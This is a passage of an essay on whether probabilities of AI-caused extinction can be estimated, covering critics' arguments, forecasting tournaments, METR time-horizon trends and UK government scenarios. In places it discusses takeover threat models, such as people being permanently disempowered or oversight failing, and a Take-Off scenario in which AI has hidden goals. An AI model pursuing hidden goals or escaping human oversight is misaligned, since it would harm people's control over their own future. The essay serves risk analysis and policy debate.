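Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. He accused Cowen of arguing that we have no idea what will happen and "therefore, it'll be fine". Alexander tried three versions of this argument but could not find a strong one.

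Very few things have ever threatened to kill everyone, and estimates of the risk from AI depend on the reference class, the set of past cases used for comparison. Perhaps a hundred major inventions have appeared since agriculture, and none of them wiped out humanity, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander counts about a dozen occasions on which one human species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and says that the newcomer wiped out its predecessor each time, which suggests a risk near 100 per cent.

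The second is that extinction is only one of many possible futures. If there are a hundred, its chance might be 1 per cent. Alexander imagines a starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. Its crew might be traders, missionaries or scientists, or they might kill everyone. Anyone could make extinction look less likely just by thinking up more alternatives.

The third is that people should ignore a danger until somebody proves it is real. Alexander recalls doctors who dismissed the idea that the new coronavirus spread between people, because no study had shown it.

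These replies are effective against treating ignorance as reassurance. They are less effective against Cowen's claim that stopping is not an option, which is his main reason for going ahead and would still matter if the risk were considerable.

### Does total uncertainty mean 50 per cent?

Alexander also argues that someone who is totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. His example is the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" He argues that anyone who gives a different figure must have some reason for it, so uncertainty alone could not justify Cowen in calling extinction a "distant possibility".

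This is the principle of indifference, and it has the same problem Keynes identified with the coloured book. Consider three outcomes: AI kills everyone, AI leaves people alive but permanently powerless, or people stay in control. A person with no idea about any of them would give each 50 per cent, for a total of 150 per cent. Giving each a third fixes the total, but it lowers the chance of extinction from a half to a third only because the list has three outcomes instead of two. Alexander made much the same objection to counting the aliens' possible motives.

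His own estimate at the time was 33 per cent. He said it came from thinking about the question a lot, so it does not depend on the 50 per cent rule. The rule's failure does not support Cowen's position either, because on Keynes's view a person who knew nothing relevant would have no grounds for calling extinction likely, unlikely or as likely as not.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more detailed case in their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They looked at three ways a forecaster might justify a probability to a sceptic and found that none works for extinction by AI.

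Most estimates of risk come from a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. An insurer looks at accidents among similar drivers, and a different choice of drivers might change the estimate by 20 per cent. Political events are harder to classify. Greece leaving the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from a treaty or a forced currency conversion. For AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They accept that AI differs from the other cases in degree, since no reference class is uniquely correct.

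A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. Nobody has a comparable theory of AI. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI needs about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, it doesn't follow that people will lose control of such an AI.

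That leaves the forecaster's own judgment, which we might trust if the forecaster has a good record. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine someone who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The forecaster's record on elections gives us no reason to believe the prediction about aliens.

### How hard it is to detect exaggerated risks

Narayanan and Kapoor add that forecasters lose little under the usual scoring rules when they overestimate rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who answer different sets of questions. The true probabilities in each set are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that G says 1 per cent whenever the true probability is lower, even if it is one in a million.

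The calculation uses two scoring rules. The Brier score is the usual squared penalty. The logarithmic score depends on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so it penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

Suppose G's lowest forecast is *ε* = 0.01. F does better only on questions where the true probability is below *ε*, which make up a fraction *ε* of all questions. On those questions, F's average advantage is roughly *ε* under the logarithmic score and *ε*² under the Brier score. Averaged over all questions, it is roughly *ε*² (one ten-thousandth) under the logarithmic score and *ε*³ (one millionth) under the Brier score.

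Chance variation can easily outweigh such a small difference. Individual scores have a variance of about 0.1, so the average of *N* scores typically differs from its expected value by about √(0.1/*N*). For this error to be smaller than F's advantage, *N* must be of the order of 1/*ε*⁴ under the logarithmic score, or 1/*ε*⁶ under the Brier score. Being 95 per cent sure that F comes out ahead therefore takes about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score and about a trillion under the Brier score.

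These numbers are large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, their scores would be identical on the 99 per cent of questions that G's floor does not affect, so luck on those questions would cancel out. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either rule, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent. Tournament organisers could in principle find 1,000 such questions, for example on bank failures or floods. They could then identify people who overestimate the probability of rare events in general, but not who is right about AI, because AI catastrophe has no reference class.

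### An objection to policy, not to probability

Narayanan and Kapoor do not reject probabilities for unprecedented events in principle, and say they "largely agree" with Alexander on that question. Alexander restated his view in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), where his examples include a landing on Mars before 2050 and AI destroying humanity this century. He also holds there that a probability does not describe how much information a person has, and does not need to. Keynes had similarly separated probability from weight.

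Alexander's defence therefore does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. They do not object to companies or researchers using such estimates. But they think a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that a guess is not enough to justify, for example, banning the open release of AI models. They also distrust expected-value calculations here, because if extinction counts as an almost unlimited loss, even a tiny probability of it outweighs everything else, much as in Pascal's wager on the existence of God.

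In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that make sense across a range of possible risks and do some good even if the risk is negligible. This is close to what Keynes and Kay and King recommend, although the essay's argument does not depend on their work.

### The estimates themselves

Narayanan and Kapoor's main evidence that estimates disagree is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022. According to Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts went through four stages of forecasting and debate between June and October. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* says the experts came from several fields.

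Participants could earn money by persuading others, but few changed their minds. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates of the probability that AI would cause extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25 to 12 per cent. Three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1 per cent or less. Because the organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay out prizes, they rewarded people for predicting one another's forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that this may encourage later forecasters to stay near the published medians whether or not there is new evidence.

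Other surveys used different questions. In its *FAQ* on a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts defends the median of 5 per cent for extinction or something similar, arguing that most of its differently worded questions produced the same figure. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* covers 59 people who attended a meeting on existential risk in February 2026. The newest expert figures are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), based on a survey in May and June.

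| Group | Outcome | Median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 0.38% | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similar, no fixed date | 5% | AI Impacts |
| AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, any cause | 25% | *Survey of AI safety leaders* |
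| AI experts, 2026 | AI catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid | Forecasting Research Institute |

The groups in the table answered different questions, so their estimates do not show a rising trend. A catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave most people alive, and people could lose power without dying. The estimates also depend on who answers, since people who attend a meeting on existential risk have usually decided already that the risk is serious. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience for a talk at Harvard gave an average of 50.5 per cent before it began, compared with 16.2 per cent among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023.

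Some of the disagreement is about how soon powerful AI will arrive. The 2026 experts' median estimate is five times as high if AI progresses rapidly, so two people who agree about how dangerous a powerful AI would be may still report very different risks.

Estimates by named individuals vary even more. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists figures from below 0.01 per cent, for the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9 per cent, for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at above 10 per cent. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that such a figure sounds scientific but has no data behind it. She repeated the figure correctly but misreported the deadline as 2030.

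The economist Tim Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, quotes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10 per cent probability "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford sees more promise in a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters also predict smaller disasters, such as AI causing a thousand deaths. People can check those forecasts and might learn something about larger risks from the results. The forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5 per cent by 2030 and below 5 per cent by 2050.

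Harford doubts that an accurate forecast would be much use by itself. He describes a mainframe manufacturer that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power but never seriously asked what kind of machines would supply it. The company could have forecast demand perfectly and still not foreseen laptops and game consoles.

### Possibilities missing from the list

In *What are the odds?* (2025), the philosopher Marco Grossi cites Keynes's 1937 article and Knight for the distinction between risk and uncertainty. He is the only critic discussed here who cites Keynes by name. He criticizes a model by the philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in which humanity avoids catastrophe if any one of four things happens: AI never becomes extremely powerful, people ban AI research, powerful AI has harmless goals (alignment), or people can detect and disable dangerous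 systems (oversight).

Grossi asks what someone would conclude who gave each of these a 50 per cent chance, assuming that the earlier ones had failed. The answer changes with the way that person divides up the possibilities:

| Assumption | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Four ways to survive | 0.5⁴ = 6.25% |
| Half of all oversight methods need aligned AI, so they fail if alignment fails | 0.5³ × 0.75 ≈ 9.4% |
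| A third need aligned AI and another third need a ban | 0.5³ × 5/6 ≈ 10.4% |
| Four ways to survive, plus one nobody has thought of | 0.5⁵ ≈ 3.1% |
| Four ways to survive, plus four nobody has thought of | 0.5⁸ ≈ 0.39% |

The highest figure is more than 26 times the lowest, although the person has learned nothing about AI that would favour one over another. Keynes's example of the British Isles has the same problem. Grossi calls it state-space uncertainty, which means not knowing whether the list of possibilities is complete. He concludes that we probably cannot give even a range for the chance of catastrophe, only a figure that depends on what we assume about the unknown possibilities. Unknown ways to survive lower the figure in this model, but unknown dangers would raise it.

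Grossi also describes option uncertainty, or not knowing what an action will lead to. Nuclear accidents made people wary of building reactors, and he suggests that research on safer designs then slowed. Similarly, a failed attempt to ban powerful AI might leave people with outdated methods for controlling it.

The Violet Hour's *Probabilities, Prioritization, and Bayesian Mindset* makes a similar point. A poker player does well to calculate the odds of an opponent's hand, but someone who has never heard of cards should first ask what the game is. The Violet Hour doubts that forecasters understand the future of AI well enough to move on from that question to calculating odds.

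### Why people misread each other's numbers

In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, from April 2023, the AI researcher Richard Ngo explains why the two sides often misunderstand each other. Some people report the probability that their own model of the future implies. Others first adjust for Knightian uncertainty, by which Ngo means what the model may have missed. When someone in the first group puts the chance of catastrophe at 90 per cent, someone in the second hears an absurd claim to have foreseen almost everything. They then argue about whether anyone can predict the future and never discuss the reasons for expecting a catastrophe.

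Suppose a person's model gives a 90 per cent chance of catastrophe, but the person thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. They then need a second estimate for the case where it is wrong. If that estimate is 5 per cent, the overall figure is 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 5 = 56 per cent, and if it is 50 per cent, the overall figure is 74 per cent. A reader of Ngo's post pointed out that, in general, doubt about a model is reassuring only if there is a separate reason to expect things to go well.

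Ngo admits that people who adjust for the unknown often just count it as "no catastrophe", which in this example would give 54 per cent. This is a numerical version of the mistake Alexander accused Cowen of making. Ngo advises speakers to describe their models instead, for example by saying that they see very few plausible ways to survive. He uses "Knightian" more loosely than Knight did, since he is willing to put a number on this uncertainty.

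### Caution or restraint

If nobody can justify a probability of catastrophe, governments might conclude either that they should not restrict AI or that they should be careful with it. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how they could dismiss every estimate as unreliable and still say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk. The reader also wanted policies that would work even if the risk turned out to be high. The essay has a partial answer in a footnote, where Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the burden of proof lies with those who propose restrictions, because restrictions limit people's freedom. This is a political principle, and someone who cares more about safety could place the burden on the companies building AI instead.

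*Big bang, low bar* (2023) argues that the greater the possible damage, the less evidence we should need before taking a risk seriously. The philosopher Richard Chappell made a similar argument in *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (January 2026). He argues that people will sooner or later develop AI far more capable than themselves, and that it would be unreasonable to put the chance of this happening within five years below 1 per cent. We cannot be confident, he says, that humanity would survive it for long, and even slower progress could gradually leave people powerless. He concludes that AI calls for urgent research and precautions, because we should not neglect credible near-term risks of this kind.

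Chappell's argument depends on the 1 per cent, though not on a p(doom). One reader objected that such AI might arrive in any of a great many decades, so the chance for any single decade must be far lower. Another started from a 25 per cent chance over the next century, divided it evenly into 2.5 per cent per decade, and cut that to a fifth for the coming decade. The result was 0.5 per cent, which the reader still found worrying. Both readers spread the probability over decades they had no initial reason to distinguish, and their answers differed partly because they counted different numbers of decades.

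Chappell himself gave a better reply, which was that a breakthrough is more likely in a decade that follows surprising progress than in an arbitrary one. Keynes would have accepted that comparison without numerical probabilities. The first reader also objected that nobody can usefully study the safety of a technology that does not exist yet, and Chappell said he did not know enough to judge that objection.

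In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says he doesn't know how worried to be, and that this is a reason for more people to think about the question. He joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save more than eight million lives in expectation. This calculation depends only on the change in the risk, so the result is the same whether the risk starts at 30 per cent or 1 per cent.

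For a costly law, the size of the risk matters more. Suppose a law would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and extinction would be 1,000 times as bad as the cost of the law. The law is worthwhile if the risk is above 1 per cent. It would be justified at the AI experts' median of 3 per cent in 2022, but not at the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent. If extinction were 10,000 times as bad, the law would be justified at both medians.

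The calculation also assumes that the law would reduce the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting development would increase it, a higher p(doom) weakens the case for the law. Grossi's example of a failed ban shows how a restriction could increase the risk, but there is no record of past bans on superintelligent AI from which to judge how likely that is.

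## Forecasts of AI progress and what their record shows

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. Timelines may resemble one of Keynes's 1937 examples of matters that nobody can calculate, "the obsolescence of a new invention". But people can check a timeline when its date arrives, which they cannot do with a forecast of extinction, and many forecasts of AI progress have now reached their dates.

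### The case that nobody can calculate AI's path

In his 2025 talk, King said that people can imagine a new technology in general terms but cannot predict the path it will take, and he gave AI as an example. He argued that the process by which technologies rise and fall keeps changing, so past cases do not provide a known probability distribution for the next one. He did not mean that inventions are always a complete surprise, since people imagined space travel long before anyone achieved it.

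In December 2025, the columnist Clive Crook applied King's idea to AI and the American economy in The Sydney Morning Herald's *After every economic norm is blithely tossed aside, what's the future?* He argued that experts' models rest on data from before AI and before the American government abandoned its usual trade, tax and monetary policies. He thought the economy might crash or be close to a productivity revolution, and that anyone who claims to know is "either lying or deluded".

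This is a good argument against claiming to know what will happen. A forecaster who gives a crash a 20 per cent chance claims much less, and the value of such forecasts depends on how they turn out.

### Forecasting milestones

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction, accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as a score on a test or an effect on jobs. They argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that milestones are neither unique nor rare, so someone who has predicted several well will probably predict the next one well. They also think a government needs less justification to prepare for economic disruption than to restrict AI.

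The wording of a milestone can make a forecast much less useful than it looks. The forecasting website Metaculus asked whether machines would reach "intelligence parity" with humans before 2040, and defined parity as performance on graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science. More than 1,300 forecasters together put the chance at 96 per cent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with that estimate but thought it meant little for policy, because exam results do not even show whether AI can replace workers. A vaguer term such as "human-level AI" is closer to what governments want to know about, but people could disagree about whether it had arrived even after watching the same events.

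### What forecasters expected and what happened

By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to what AI went on to achieve:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
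| Score on MMLU, a test covering many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the four results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would imply about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. But the same improvements in AI raised all the scores, so the superforecasters' error was closer to one large mistake than four separate ones.

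The participants underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Assuming that forecasters are always too cautious about technology would therefore have improved the AI forecasts but made the climate forecasts worse.

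Individual participants also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that assumed current trends would continue. The median of all their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend formula either. The formulas did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen, or quantities that change slowly. For AI, it would have been a serious mistake to assume, like the investors Keynes described, that the existing state of affairs would continue. It was safer to assume that AI would keep changing at its existing rate.

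The institute also compared participants' short-run accuracy with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero, so the results do not favour either side of the dispute about extinction. The accuracy scores also covered questions about energy and weapons, so this is only a weak test of whether people who understood AI better were more worried about it.

### The forecasts of 2025 and 2026

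More recent forecasts have mostly been too low as well. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since the progress they expected within six months took six to 18 months.

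Todd, a writer on AI who belongs to a forecasting panel, included his own predictions. In August 2025 he forecast that AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97 per cent in 2030. AI reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. AI researchers were further off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median estimate was that AI would not solve an open problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of mathematical questions, until about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published its AI's solution to one. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by December 2027 at 7 per cent.

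Todd attributes his early mistakes to the fact that, at the start of 2025, nobody could tell whether the previous year's faster progress would last or slow to the older trend. He often chose a figure halfway between the two, which is a sensible response to uncertainty, but the faster trend continued.

Not all the forecasts were too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also thinks his forecast of AI companies' revenue may prove too high. All his comparisons come from one period in which AI progress sped up, so they do not show that forecasters would also be too cautious during a slowdown.

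A survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* collected shorter-range forecasts, which were more accurate. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60 per cent and the result was 72.6 per cent. The one large error was on Cybench, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The FrontierMath forecast for the end of 2025 was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later, so at least some people had anticipated the pace of progress.

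These errors are a good reason to distrust any precise date or score. But most of the errors about AI's abilities were underestimates. Uncertainty about the pace of AI was not evidence that it would be slow, and someone who planned for slow progress because "nobody knows" would have been further from the truth than many of the forecasters.

### Extrapolating METR's trend

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known trend in AI progress. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then has AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models reach up to 27 hours.

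If horizons kept doubling every 3.6 months, they would grow about tenfold in a year, from 27 hours to about 270, or more than a month and a half of work at 167 working hours a month. If they doubled every seven months instead, close to the long-run rate METR first reported, they would reach only about 90 hours. After two years, the two rates would give about 2,700 hours and 290 hours, so a forecaster has to decide how much of the recent speedup will last.

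The past doubling time of METR's time horizons is fairly secure. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain, since a consistent error in the human task times could raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

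But the past rate does not determine the future one. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* finds that four growth curves fit the data equally well. On one curve, horizons reach 125 years of human work between June 2031 and October 2033, and on another, between July 2028 and March 2032. A note from METR (2026), by one of the original study's main authors, describes a forecasting model that is even more sensitive to its assumptions. In that model, AI first automates coding as early as 2028 or as late as 2050, depending on how much easier each doubling is assumed to be than the last.

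The doubling time could change in either direction. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, probably in large part because AI helps with the research. This acceleration could shorten the doubling time further, but outsiders cannot check the estimate properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. A shortage of computing power or data could lengthen the doubling time.

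Extrapolating a trend also means treating each doubling of the time horizon as an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds that going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The irregularity is mostly between 2 and 30 minutes, so it affects the interpretation of past progress more than forecasts that start from today's horizons.

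The largest assumption is that progress on METR's tasks carries over to other work. The January note reports that time horizons for computer tasks that depend on vision were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks. It also warns that most human projects lasting months involve working with other people, while METR's tasks at the time did not. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates based on METR's trend with data on real work inside two AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, the estimated time horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's data implied and 41 times longer than Google's. METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, but its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

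A forecast can also be judged wrong too early. In January 2026 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used the trend to predict a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a range of 15 to 40. By March, Cotra considered this much too low because a new model had already reached about 12 hours (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The 12-hour estimate had a margin of error from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to Cotra's original prediction, but METR had added harder tasks in the meantime, so the two are not exactly comparable.

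### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compares ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions. The professionals won by an average of 0.26 points per question, down from about 20 in the second quarter of 2025. If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 94 per cent of the time. The result is consistent with a tie but does not prove one, and people earned the four highest individual scores. On a separate set of questions, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also found the two sides about level.

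These results show that software can draw useful probabilities from public information, but they cover only the near future. In the spring round, Metaculus scored 297 questions about events between January and May 2026. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that such short-term questions limit what can be concluded, though the company has an interest in the comparison because it sells the services of human superforecasters.

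In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) thinks researchers now need to find out how quickly this success declines on other kinds of question. One kind is conditional, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Governments face conditional questions whenever they consider a law on AI, because they need to know how much it would change the risk. AI forecasters make it easy to collect thousands of forecasts, but people still have to wait for the outcomes. A good score on elections and interest rates does not prove that a forecaster can predict something that has never happened.

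### Planning with scenarios

A government can also plan for several futures without forecasting which will happen. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five for British policymakers:

| Scenario | AI progress | Situation by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Slows | AI replaces workers in a limited range of jobs, and defences contain most harms |
| Open Frontier | Slows | Freely available models are nearly as good as the best, and misuse is widespread |
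| Augmented Growth | Continues | The economy booms, and people stay involved in most tasks |
| Transformation Economy | Continues | AI replaces a large share of office workers, and most profits go overseas |
| Take-Off | Accelerates sharply | AI outperforms experts at nearly all mental work and has hidden goals |

The office developed its method in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important and very uncertain factors, such as how capable AI would become and how far countries would cooperate. Taking two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. The team removed the implausible or inconsistent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most varied and informative. For the 2026 edition, the office made job losses a sixth factor, rewrote every scenario and added a new one, Augmented Growth, to better balance risks and opportunities.

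The office assigns no probabilities to the scenarios. It says that estimating their likelihood is outside the report's scope. It also says that neither more data nor calculation can remove this kind of uncertainty, a view close to Kay and King's. The office leaves new British policies out of the scenarios so that departments can add a policy and ask how it would perform in each.

Suppose a department plans to retrain 50,000 office workers a year. That might be enough in the Slow Burn scenario, but it would be far too little in Transformation Economy, where AI can do most remote work from 2029. The department could instead start small and agree in advance to expand the programme if job losses pass a certain level. This plan would work in both scenarios, so the department wouldn't have to decide now which is more likely.

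Some choices are harder to postpone. If a precaution is expensive and helps only in Take-Off, a minister has to judge, without help from the scenarios, whether Take-Off is likely enough to justify the cost.

Choosing the scenarios also involves forecasting, because someone has to decide which outcomes are plausible. At the lowest level of ability the office considered for 2030, AI helps with scientific discoveries but cannot make breakthroughs by itself. The report came out in June 2026, and that September OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem, so the lowest level was already out of date, at least in mathematics.
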